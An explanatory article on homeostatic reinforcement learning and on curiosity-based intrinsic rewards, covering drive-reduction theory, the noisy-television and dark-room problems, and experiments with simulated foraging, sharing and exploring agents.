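Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals act before they have any deficit. In a 1980 experiment, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day the rats' temperature dropped significantly, but over eight days the drop faded away. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, and so to increase their own drive.

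An agent that adds up future rewards can learn to act before a need arises. Suppose a bell warns an animal of cold that will lower its temperature by 2 degrees for one step, and the animal can shiver when it hears the bell. The penalty at each step is the drive, defined as the squared deviation from the set point, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the animal does nothing, it is at its set point and then 2 degrees too cold, for a total discounted penalty of 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. If it warms itself by 1 degree at the bell, it is 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, for a total of 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. Shivering adds a penalty of 1 at the bell but reduces the later discounted penalty from 3.96 to 0.99.

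Keramati and Gutkin (2011) show that, when γ is close to 1, the best amount of advance warming is half the coming temperature drop. This result requires n to be greater than m. If the drive is plain distance from the setpoint, one large deviation is no worse than two small ones, and it is best not to warm in advance. If γ is exactly 1, every amount of advance warming gives a total reward of zero.

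Simulations confirm that an agent can find this policy by trial and error. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues presents one in which a bell precedes the cold. Before learning, the simulated animal's temperature falls below the set point on every trial. Afterwards, it shivers when the bell rings but not when nothing is happening, and keeps its long-run temperature near the optimum. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals can learn an arbitrary act for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. In their view, rival accounts that treat anticipation as only a reflex do not predict this.

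### Caution and detours

If large deviations are disproportionately bad, an agent will avoid gambles. Suppose it is 6 units short of food, its drive is the square of the shortfall, and its reward is the reduction in drive. Getting 3 units for certain would earn 36 − 9 = 27. An even chance of 6 units or nothing would provide the same amount of food on average, but would earn either 36 or 0, an average of 18. Keramati and Gutkin gave a simulated animal a choice between two compartments that supplied equal amounts of energy on average, one steadily and the other erratically. The animal learned to prefer the steady one.

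Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. The agent in this example would lose 81 − 36 = 45 if it dropped three units further. Yoshida and colleagues see a match with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The match is partial because Kahneman and Tversky found that people often gamble to avoid a loss, whereas this agent is cautious about losses too. Keramati and Gutkin list this difference between people's attitudes to risk in gains and losses among the things their drive function cannot yet explain.

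The same agent will accept a worse state now for a better one later. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as an example. An infection disturbs the immune system, and raising the body's temperature adds a second deviation but helps end the first. Suppose the drive would be 4 for ten hours without fever, while with fever it would be 6 for three hours, followed by recovery. The total before discounting would be 40 without fever and 18 with it. An observer who saw only the first three hours would think the agent was failing to regulate itself.

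Even when the end result is the same in either order, an agent will take an outcome that reduces its deviation from the setpoint before one that increases it, because discounting makes later harm count for less. Keramati and Gutkin expect animals to do the same.

### Friston's objection

*eLife* rejected the theory but reconsidered it after an appeal. One of the first reviewers wrote "as the author of the free energy principle", which identifies him as the neuroscientist Karl Friston. That principle, the theory behind the Pong experiment, holds that living things act to minimise surprise. Friston enjoyed the paper but found it "a little self-evident" that optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system so as to minimise a total penalty, can apply to homeostasis. He saw a deeper challenge in explaining why homeostasis should give rise to optimal control. He also objected that free parameters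 such as n, m and the discount factor undermine any claim that the behaviour is optimal, since different values make different behaviour optimal.

Keramati and Gutkin replied by adding a comparison of the two theories, in which they proposed that the drive is a form of surprise. If evolution has left a species with a typical range of internal states, and the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the drive, then the drive equals the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant. A state with a drive of 2 is about one-seventh as probable as the set point. They also suggested that evolution determines the exponents and the set points. In their view, the theories still differ in that theirs specifies an algorithm in which the brain computes a reward and learns from it, while the free energy principle does not need reward.

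This connects the theories but doesn't answer the challenge, because calling the drive surprise does not explain why an animal should reduce it by maximising discounted reward. In the second round of review, another reviewer similarly objected that the proof holds only because of how the authors define reward, and they added "Within this framework" to their abstract. Friston's description of the core result is fair, since the result takes only a few lines of algebra. The theory is more valuable for its less obvious consequences, such as shivering at a bell. For an artificial agent, the question of why it should reduce its drive this way hardly arises, because an engineer installs both the drive and the learning algorithm.

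The complaint about free parameters recurs in a later paper on energy homeostasis by Oliver Hulme and co-authors, which criticises control theory and reinforcement learning for relying on circular definitions or "unprincipled drive functions". One remedy is to tie the drive to the chance of survival. According to Yoshida and colleagues, *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019) argues that the drive function's properties are compatible with survival curves from ecology. An engineer could do something similar for a robot by measuring how often it breaks down at each temperature or level of charge.

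### A body that changes by itself

In the original theory the internal state stays put when the agent does nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Real bodies burn fuel and get tired. In their version the internal state drifts continuously, and the reward at each moment is the speed at which the drive is falling. The equivalence becomes

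V = d + ln(γ) × J

Here V is the discounted reward from now on, d is the current drive, and J is the discounted deviation from now on. The logarithm of γ is negative when γ is below 1, so the policy with the highest V has the lowest J. When γ is 0.9, its logarithm is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version. γ also has a clearer meaning in this version, because it discounts by elapsed time rather than by the number of actions.

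The equivalence holds despite the drift, because the algebra depends only on the sequence of drives, not on what caused them. But the drift means the agent can no longer solve the problem by resting. Laurencon and colleagues simulated an agent that began with a drive function but no knowledge of its surroundings or how its body worked, and it learned where to find each resource it needed. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with two resources.

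An agent whose rewards depend on its bodily needs must have its internal state among its inputs, because the same act can be rewarded when the agent is hungry and punished when it is full. This greatly increases the number of situations it has to learn about. With five needs, ten levels of each and 100 locations, there are ten million combinations. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin thought that learning over all such combinations was close to impossible in practice, and recommended methods that generalise from one combination to others. Neural networks now do this well enough for simulated animals to learn to walk and forage.

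Yoshida and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce how much an agent must learn. The cost depends only on the body's state, while the agent acts mainly on the outside world, by moving to places where it can find what the body lacks. The agent could therefore start with a model of its own body, which is fairly predictable, and learn only about the world. People, for example, can tell roughly when they will next be hungry even in a city they have never visited.

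Drive reduction is less useful for finding food. A hungry agent in an unfamiliar place gets no reward for searching until it finds food, and its growing hunger produces negative reward whether it searches well or badly. Yoshida and colleagues regard curiosity as a complement to bodily drives because it can reward the search itself. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) adds that bodily needs continue to constrain behaviour when there is nothing new to discover.

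## What have agents learned from bodily needs alone?

Agents rewarded almost entirely for the state of their simulated bodies have learned to walk, find food, avoid poison, fight enemies and build shelters. In most of these experiments, an agent without the skill would soon have died, so the environment strongly influenced what it learned. A few experiments change only the drive or only the environment, which makes them the most useful for separating the two influences.

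### Walking to food

Yoshida replaced the homeostat's random search with reinforcement learning and based the reward on the agent's probability of surviving over many steps. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their internal variables, in some environments from visual input. The reward contained no rule about food or poison, but the agents' world contained both, so survival depended mostly on telling them apart.

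Those agents chose from a short list of actions. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) studied agents that had to control their movements continuously. They compared several reward definitions from earlier studies and found that rewarding reductions in drive worked best.

The numbers in the 2024 nutrition experiment by Yoshida and colleagues suggest why an agent may learn more easily from changes in its drive than from a penalty for the drive's size. Their four-legged agent has eight joints and lives in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying one nutrient. Both nutrients have a set point of 0 and fall by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball adds 0.1 to its nutrient. When one nutrient is 0.5 below its set point, the agent loses about 0.015 points of reward per step as the shortage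 grows, and gains 9 points at once when it eats a ball that supplies that nutrient. If the agent instead lost points equal to its drive at every step, it would lose 25 per step before the meal and 16 per step after it. The benefit of eating would then be a somewhat smaller penalty spread over hundreds of steps, which is much harder to trace back to the meal.

The animal dies if its level of either nutrient leaves the range from −1 to 1. If it starts at the set point and never moves, it lives for about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time. To last a full episode of 60,000 steps, it needs at least 80 balls of each colour.

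In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues call whole-body movement a "side effect" of controlling internal states and report that the method has also worked on real robots. That description fits the foraging well, but in the nutrition experiment the posture penalty gave the animal some help in learning to walk. If the tilt is in radians, an animal lying on its side would lose about 0.012 points per step, nearly as much as it loses from hunger at a shortage of 0.5. The designers had specified that the animal should stay upright, but not that it should walk or look for food.

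The main aim of that experiment was to find out how an animal's metabolism shapes its diet. The researchers trained three groups with the same reward and the same learning settings, but with different bodies:

- In one group, the two nutrients rose and fell independently.
- In another, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other.
- In the last, one nutrient stayed constant whatever the animal ate.

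They then offered food with a fixed mixture of nutrients, so the animals could not balance their diet, and measured how much they ate over 8,000 steps. Biologists have done the same with locusts and found three typical compromises between too much of one nutrient and too little of the other. The three simulated groups reproduced all three, although the averages cover only animals that survived the test. During ordinary foraging, animals with independent nutrients ate whichever one they lacked, while animals that could substitute one for the other ate only when they were short of both. So the animals' diet depended on their bodies as well as on the drive they shared.

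Some of what the animals learned worked only in the field where they had learned it. In the tests, balls of every colour had the same contents. When animals with independent nutrients were short of the blue one, they seem to have kept collecting blue balls, even when these contained mostly red nutrient, and they ended up with too much red. They had apparently learned that blue balls cure a blue shortage, and they could not unlearn this because training had ended.

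What agents learn from bodily needs also depends on how resources are laid out. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes simulated foragers that minimise a combination of homeostatic error and the cost of moving. They show signs of planning when resources are sparse, but would have no reason to plan if food were always within reach.

### Shelters in Crafter

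Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, similar to Minecraft, in which the player needs food, water and sleep and is attacked by monsters. Researchers normally reward agents for achievements such as drinking, eating and defeating a zombie. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, the agent's only aim was to keep its body in balance, yet it learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters.

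The shelters are the most impressive result, because the agent had to learn to collect and place blocks in a chain of actions that helped its body only later. No part of its reward measured building, so this was side-effect learning on a larger scale than walking to a food ball.

Crafter's rules make shelters worth building, because a sleeping player is an easy target for monsters and walls keep them out. Without monsters, an agent driven only by bodily needs would have little reason to build anything. It also has no reason to mine diamonds, one of the hardest achievements on the usual list, because diamonds don't affect the player's health or hunger. Such an agent will probably learn the parts of a world that affect its body and neglect the rest.

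### Surprise and the dark room

A method called SMiRL, for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, shows the influence of the environment most clearly. It has no hunger and no fixed set point. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for being in situations that resembled what they had already experienced:

r = ln p(s)

Here s is the current state, and p is its probability under a statistical model of the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. The agent updates this model after every step. A familiar state has a high probability and so earns a high reward.

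The researchers illustrate the idea with a robot that meets four kinds of weather equally often. The model gives each a probability of about a quarter, so the robot's reward averages ln(1/4), or −1.39, per step. If the robot builds a hut and goes inside, the reward drops further at first because the view is unfamiliar. But after many steps indoors, the model gives that view a probability close to 1, and the reward rises towards 0.

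According to *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020), such an agent can raise its reward by returning to familiar states, or by acting so that its model changes and its future states become more familiar, as the robot does when it moves into the hut. The learner receives the model's current parameters along with the state, which makes the second strategy possible.

In Tetris, falling blocks gradually fill the board unless the player clears rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent whose task reward penalised losing. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. Two kinds of novelty-seeking agent did badly in the same environments. In Tetris they made increasingly varied patterns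 of blocks instead of clearing them, and at the cliff they jumped off.

In a calm world the same reward produces passivity, since an agent that does nothing keeps seeing the same things. To measure how calm a world is, the researchers compared three agents: one that minimises surprise, one that seeks novelty and one that acts at random. They measured how varied each agent's states were, using entropy, then subtracted the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and added the differences. The total is negative when disorder arises by itself and an agent has to work to suppress it, and positive when an agent has to work to find anything new.

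| Environment | Total difference in entropy |
|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | −8.3 |
| River Raid | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 14.3 |

The last four are games for the Atari console. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, because few are as clearly unstable as Tetris or Doom.

Critics of Friston's free energy principle had raised the same problem, known as the dark room problem. If living things act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there until they starve. Defenders usually reply that animals inherit some expectations, including that they will be fed, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. This reply doesn't help a standard SMiRL agent, because its model starts empty in each episode. In arguing for their method, Berseth and colleagues in effect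 give a different reply, that real environments are full of disturbances, so an agent has to act to keep its surroundings predictable.

One of their own experiments shows the limits of that reply. Enemies pursue the agent through a haunted house with a safe room they cannot enter. The trained agent searches for the doors, accepting more surprise early on, and reaches the safe room, where it meets much less surprise. The safe room is effectively a dark room. The agent learned to search because the room was hard to reach, and once it is inside, its drive gives it no reason to learn anything else. An agent trained only to minimise surprise did not explore enough to find the room, so the researchers added a bonus for visiting new states. A humanoid on a treadmill likewise learned to walk well only when they added curiosity.

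Designers can also supply the expectations that evolution gives an animal. When Berseth and colleagues filled an agent's model in advance with a picture of a chosen Tetris board, the agent tried to recreate the pattern. Filling the model with eight recorded walks helped a humanoid that was rewarded for walking learn faster and fall less. These expectations work much like set points, and whoever supplies them chooses a goal for the agent.

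A drifting internal state, as in Laurencon and colleagues' agents, also protects against passivity, because a battery runs down even if the agent stays in a dark room.

### Helping a hungry partner

An agent driven only by its own needs may fail to learn a skill that its environment makes valuable. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a simple simulation inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low at each step, and food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

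The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. The researchers trained possessors under four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

- The possessor had only its own drive and could not observe the partner's energy.
- It could observe the partner's energy, but its drive stayed the same.
- It could not observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own.
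- It could observe the partner's energy, and half of the partner's drive counted towards its own.

Agents that held food did not learn to share it when they had only their own drive, even if they could observe their partner's energy. They did learn to share when their drive included the partner's. Of these agents, those that could observe the partner's energy were better at passing food when it was low, while the others passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry.

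The selfish possessors let their partners starve, even though this ended the episode for both, probably because of the drive-reduction reward. A possessor that keeps itself fed gets a total reward of roughly zero in the long run, because it loses reward when its energy falls and gains the same amount back at its next meal. Ending the episode therefore doesn't reduce its total reward. If it had received a point for every step it survived, it would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner.

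In a second simulation, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to the other. Yoshida and Man then replaced its direct access to the partner's energy with an "expression", five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from that energy. The two agents had identical networks, so the possessor could learn to decode its own expressions and then apply the decoder to its partner's. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average. Ranges cover two versions of the experiment, in which the possessor received either the expression itself or the decoded energy.

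| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| A share of the partner's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and receives no food survives for 333 steps, so the possessors in the first row gave away almost no food. The decoder's contribution is less clear. Training the decoder made a large difference when the possessor had both kinds of access, but when the possessor had only a share of the partner's drive, the results with trained and untrained decoders were within each other's margin of error. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to work at all, and they have only a tentative explanation for why it did.

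In a third simulation, both agents could move around an open field. At each step, each agent had a one-in-2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Agents that shared a drive learned to rescue each other.

The experiments are good evidence that the drive itself matters, because the outcome changed when the researchers changed the drive but not the world. They are weaker evidence that helping emerges from self-preservation, because the researchers had written the partner's welfare into the possessor's reward. The possessor learned for itself how to improve that welfare by fetching food, carrying it and handing it over.

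### The design of the learner

The learner's design can matter even if the drive and the world stay the same. Dulberg, Dubey and Berwian (2022), in *Modularity Benefits Reinforcement Learning Agents With Competing Homeostatic Drives*, compared two ways of keeping several internal variables in balance. In the usual design, a single network learns how good each action is for all the needs together. The modular design gives each need its own learner and reward. A hunger learner, for example, estimates only how each action will affect hunger, and a separate decision step chooses between the learners' suggestions.

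The modular agent learned from less experience and coped better with disturbances not seen in training. It also needed very little of the random exploration that engineers usually add to make an agent try new actions. Competition between the needs may explain this. When thirst takes priority, the agent goes to places its hunger learner would not have chosen, and the hunger learner can learn from what happens there.

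Memory can make a larger difference. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), agents learned to search for food through a homeostatic reward and a small penalty for every action except resting. The food was in one of three places and had a 1% chance of moving at each step. Choosing the right place produced food 90% of the time. The agent's energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with each meal, and the agent died if its energy went more than 1 unit from the set point.

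Such an agent has to eat on about 42% of steps to hold its energy steady. If it guessed at random, it would eat on only 30%, and it can last 20 steps without food from the set point. It therefore has to notice when the food has moved, look for it and remember where it is.

An agent that observed only its current energy survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. An agent that also observed its last action learned to switch places when the food moved, and it did better still when given its last four energy readings. Yoshida kept the networks' connections fixed during the tests, so these agents adapted through their memory of recent steps. This is called meta-learning, because training produces a network that can go on learning after training ends. A comparison agent that received its latest reward as an input did best and quickly reached the limit of 2,000 steps.

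All of these agents had the same drive and lived in the same world, but the successful ones had the information they needed to connect their latest actions with changes in their energy. Horibe and Yoshida had suggested in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) that homeostasis combined with meta-learning might produce both active exploration and an implicit world model. The experiment supports the suggestion about exploration, but a world with three feeding places is too simple to reveal much about world models.

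### Survival in unfamiliar worlds

Most of these agents were tested in the worlds where they had trained, so it is hard to know whether they had learned to look after themselves in general or only to survive in one place. *EVAAA* (Lee et al., 2025) introduces a set of three-dimensional environments to find out. The agent has to keep its food, water, body temperature and physical damage within safe bounds, and its reward comes from those four variables throughout. It trains on levels of increasing difficulty and is then tested on tasks it has not seen before.

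The first level has little more than food and water in an open field. Later levels add obstacles, food that appears in only one region, and finally a predator and a cycle of day and night. The researchers trained three standard learning programs. The two without a world model survived only on the easiest level. DreamerV3, which learns a world model and plans with it, did best on every level, but its performance also dropped sharply on the harder ones. Eight people tried the same tests and passed nearly all of them, far more than any program. Although the drive stayed the same, training on harder levels did not reliably improve a program's results on the new tests.

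In August 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the group's wider proposal, interoceptive AI. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, the proposal treats internal state as a context for learning and decisions as well as a source of reward. Hunger keeps its meaning when the agent's surroundings change, whereas a landmark may not. Agents in EVAAA failed completely when the researchers removed the internal variables from their inputs, which fits this idea, but any agent whose reward depends on its bodily needs requires these inputs. The proposal's applications to robots, such as a machine that learns to put less stress on a damaged part, are still ideas for future work.

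In EVAAA, some agents trained on a level where food appeared in a single random region. When they could not find the food, they learned to end the episode early instead of trying to survive, and they did the same in a test maze. This can be a good policy if an agent is penalized at every step for being away from its set points, because the penalties stop when the episode ends. A reward for reducing the drive gives an agent less reason to end the episode quickly, because of discounting.

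## How is curiosity turned into a reward?

A designer who builds a hunger drive can start from a quantity the body already has, such as stored energy. Curiosity offers no such gauge, so the designer has to decide what to measure. Researchers have tried the error in the agent's predictions, the rate at which that error falls, the rarity of a situation, the control that actions give, and the variety of things the agent can do. The program computes the chosen quantity at every step and passes it to the learner, either alone or added to a task reward with a weight β:

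total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

A small example helps to compare the first few signals. An agent is in a room with a button that always lights a lamp and a screen that shows flips of a fair coin. At each step it either presses the button or watches a flip. A lit lamp or heads counts as 1, and tails counts as 0. The agent's world model predicts each outcome with a number between 0 and 1. For the lamp and the coin separately, it adds 1 to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of trials plus 2. It first predicts 1/2 for both. After eight presses it predicts 9/10 for the lamp, but after eight flips with four heads it still predicts 1/2 for the coin.

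### Prediction error and the noisy television

The oldest of these signals is the error of the world model:

r = (o − ô)²

Here o is what the agent observes and ô is what the model predicted. For an image, the program adds up the squared errors of all the pixels. It gives the agent this sum as a reward and then trains the model on the outcome, so the agent learns to seek out prediction errors while training reduces them. Schmidhuber concedes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* that in his 1990 program he optimistically assumed the model would improve wherever its errors were large.

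In the example, that holds only for the lamp. Its squared error is 0.25 on the first press, 0.01 on the ninth and close to 0 after that. A prediction of 1/2 for the coin is off by 1/2 whether it lands heads or tails, so the squared error stays at 0.25, and no other prediction has a lower squared error on average. After a few presses the screen gives more reward than the lamp, and the agent stays in front of the screen. This is the noisy television problem, named after a screen of static that a curious agent never stops watching.

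The problem arises because prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that more data can't remove. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that, for an ideal learner, expected surprise is exactly the sum of the two. They measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the outcome, which is 1 bit for every flip if the model predicts 1/2. On the first flip, about 0.28 of that bit is information about the coin's bias and 0.72 is noise. By the 99th flip, less than 0.01 is information, but the agent still receives the whole bit as reward.

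Leaves moving in a breeze can trap an agent as a television can. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses them as an example because they matter little to the agent but are very hard to predict pixel by pixel. Prediction error can also stay high because the agent's model is too weak. A short program can compute the digits of π, but as Schmidhuber points out, a learner that only looks for statistical patterns in recent digits will do no better than chance. If such a learner were rewarded for prediction error, it could read the digits forever.

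### Changing what the agent predicts

One family of remedies keeps the reward for error but changes the thing to be predicted. Pathak and colleagues train a network to work out which action the agent took from the situations before and after it. This is called an inverse model, and to do its job it has to turn each raw image s into a shorter list of features, φ(s). A second network, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The reward is the forward model's error:

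r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next situation, φ̂ is the prediction, η sets the scale, and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists. In the example room, a newly lit lamp shows that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to include the lamp. The face of the coin carries no information about the action, so training doesn't push the network to record it. Using features also avoids a problem with predicting raw pixels, which may give every state the same bonus, according to *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

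The method can discard information that matters to the agent. Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. But training pushes the inverse model to record the car only if the car helps to identify the agent's action, for example because the agent usually steps aside when one approaches.

It also gives little protection when the agent can switch the noise on. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already playing from one the agent controls with a remote. When the agent has the remote, a burst of static is excellent evidence of which button it pressed, so the features have to encode the static. In a driving simulation where one action replaced the true observation with random numbers, an agent using inverse-model features visited 13% of the possible states,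 compared with 91% when that action was unavailable. This result suggests that inverse-model features work mainly for noise the agent cannot control, although *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls them an easy workaround for noise.

Random network distillation removes the randomness from the prediction problem itself. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses two networks. The first, the target, has random connections that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and the reward is its squared error:

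r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target f always gives the same output for the same picture. Once the second network f̂ has learned f's outputs for a picture of heads and a picture of tails, flipping the coin produces no more reward, even though nobody can predict the next flip. The reward in effect measures how unfamiliar a picture is. Static remains a problem because every frame is a new picture, at least until f̂ generalises across all of them.

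Generalisation is also the method's weakness. If the second network learned to copy the target on every possible input, the agent would get no reward for unseen places either. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* itself raises this objection, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks, the gradual disappearance of the reward signal and the need to initialise the random network properly.

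A more direct approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, one of the methods that Hou and colleagues use for comparison, predicts both the outcome and how much the outcome will vary:

r = squared error − λ × predicted variance

With λ set to 1, the reward for predicting a fair coin eventually becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But the agent has to observe the noise for some time before it can estimate the variance. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, one picture always led to itself and another led to a random digit. The rewards for both the predictable and the random transitions took about 400 steps to fall to zero. Until then the two rewards differed, which could draw an agent towards noise.

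### Rewarding improvement

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model, not its error. Learning progress is the error of the old model minus the error of the updated one:

r = error before update − error after update

Both versions of the model have to predict the same data. On the first press of the button, the prediction for the lamp rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.11 and the reward is 0.14. Once the model predicts the lamp accurately, there is nothing left to improve and the reward stops. The coin's reward fades too, because each additional flip changes the prediction less. Schmidhuber imagines a world where each red box holds a new, easily learned pattern and the blue boxes hold noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress needs only the simple policy of opening the next red box.

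Learning progress is difficult to measure because it requires a lot of computation. Ideally, the program would test the old and new models on everything the agent has experienced, but this takes more computation as the agent gets older, so practical systems test only part of the history. In 1991, Schmidhuber used an additional network that learned to predict how much the model would change. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues still wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and gave this as a reason for using prediction error in selected features.

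Hou and colleagues propose a cheaper method with two networks:

1. The world model predicts each observation, and the program stores the logarithm of its error together with the situation and the action.
2. At regular intervals the program updates the world model. It also trains an "error model" on the stored errors, which come from the previous version of the world model.
3. The reward is the error that the error model expects minus the error that the current world model makes.

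For the coin, the error model learns to predict an error of 0.25, and the world model's error is also 0.25, so the reward is zero. Comparing the world model with an old copy of itself would be easier, but a single comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the noise, their reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and is zero when the agent gains none. They call this a monotone relationship, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the reward and the information gained rise and fall together.

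In the driving simulation, noise cut this agent's coverage only from 77% to 67%. But its 77% without noise was well below the 91% reached with inverse-model features. Resistance to noise may therefore reduce exploration somewhat in worlds without noise, where every error is worth investigating.

### Information gain and disagreement

Learning progress measures better predictions, while information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent assigns a probability to every possible description θ of how its world works. The reward is the distance between its beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before it:

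r = KL( p(θ | history and new observation) ‖ p(θ | history) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Schmidhuber dates the first curious agents with this reward to 1995. In the example, θ is the chance that the lamp lights or that the coin lands heads, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table compares the three rewards, assuming that half of the earlier flips landed heads.

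| Reward | Lamp: 1st, 9th and 99th press | Coin: 1st, 9th and 99th flip |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25, 0.01, 0.0001 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0.14, 0.002, 0.000002 | 0.14, 0.04, 0.005 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.28, 0.008, 0.00007 | 0.28, 0.07, 0.007 |

Learning progress and information gain fade for both the button and the coin, but more slowly for the coin. After eight trials, the agent still has more to learn about whether the coin is slightly biased than about a button that has worked every time. So even an ideal curious agent will watch the screen for a while before it loses interest.

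Computing information gain exactly is rarely possible, because the agent would have to keep track of its beliefs about every way the world might work. A common substitute is disagreement. The designer trains several world models from different random starting points, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = Var( f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), … )

Suppose that three models at first predict probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for heads. The variance is about 0.027. After many flips they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, for a variance of less than 0.0001. Each prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every flip, but the three predictions are now nearly the same. This method requires training and running several models. In practice, their predictions about noise also take time to converge, and in the driving simulation noise reduced the coverage of an agent with this reward from 91% to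 61%.

The reward also depends on what the information is about. Belikov considers a world model that represents the current state of the world as a hidden variable, and rewards the agent for what each observation reveals about that variable. If the hidden variable is the face of a fair die, every throw reveals it completely and gives a reward of ln 6, about 1.79 nats or 2.58 bits, no matter how often the agent has thrown the die before. The coin would give 1 bit per flip. The reward fades only if it measures information about the lasting rules of the world, such as the die's bias.

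This helps to explain a disagreement over information gain. The table suggests that information gain solves the noisy-television problem, whereas *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* calls the noisy television the characteristic paradox of information gain. That paper approximates information gain with a formula that favours surprising transitions, and its example has a viewer who does not know that the screen shows only noise. Under the exact definition, an ideal learner eventually works out that there is nothing to learn and stops watching.

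### Can a pretrained model measure learning progress?

Measuring learning progress usually means retraining a network again and again as the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a sequence model could avoid this. Such a model, of the kind used for language, can adapt its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its connections, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers train it in advance on many environments and then freeze it. To find out what an observation was worth, they hide that observation from the model and check how much worse it predicts everything that came later:

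r = Σ [ log p(later observation | history) − log p(later observation | history with this one hidden) ]

A flip of a coin that the agent already knows to be fair is worth nothing, because hiding it doesn't change any later prediction.

Their main theoretical result is that, in environments where each situation depends partly on the last one, no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal information gain in every case. The formula above, for example, also rewards information that is useful only for a moment. Seeing where a ball is now helps an agent predict where it will be next, even if the agent learns nothing about how balls move.

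The result is better for experiments in which each outcome depends only on the agent's action and fixed hidden rules, because the reward then approaches information gain from below as the episode gets longer. Classic learning progress, measured on the observation the model has just learned from, overestimates information gain, but the gap shrinks with experience.

The researchers tested this in three such settings, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. When the game's feedback was reliable, agents rewarded for surprise did as well as the others. They then made one colour in each game scramble the feedback on any guess containing it. Agents rewarded for surprise now gathered less useful evidence than agents that guessed at random, while both learning-progress rewards still worked well.

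The paper's method therefore measures learning progress with much less computation, but only for a limited class of problems. The designer needs a large set of similar environments for the advance training, and the program calculates the rewards at the end of an episode. The sequence model also trained on random actions, so its predictions may get worse once a curious agent starts acting more purposefully.

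### Covering rarely visited states

A designer can avoid prediction altogether and reward the agent for going where it has seldom been. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a common bonus is

r = 1 / √N(s)

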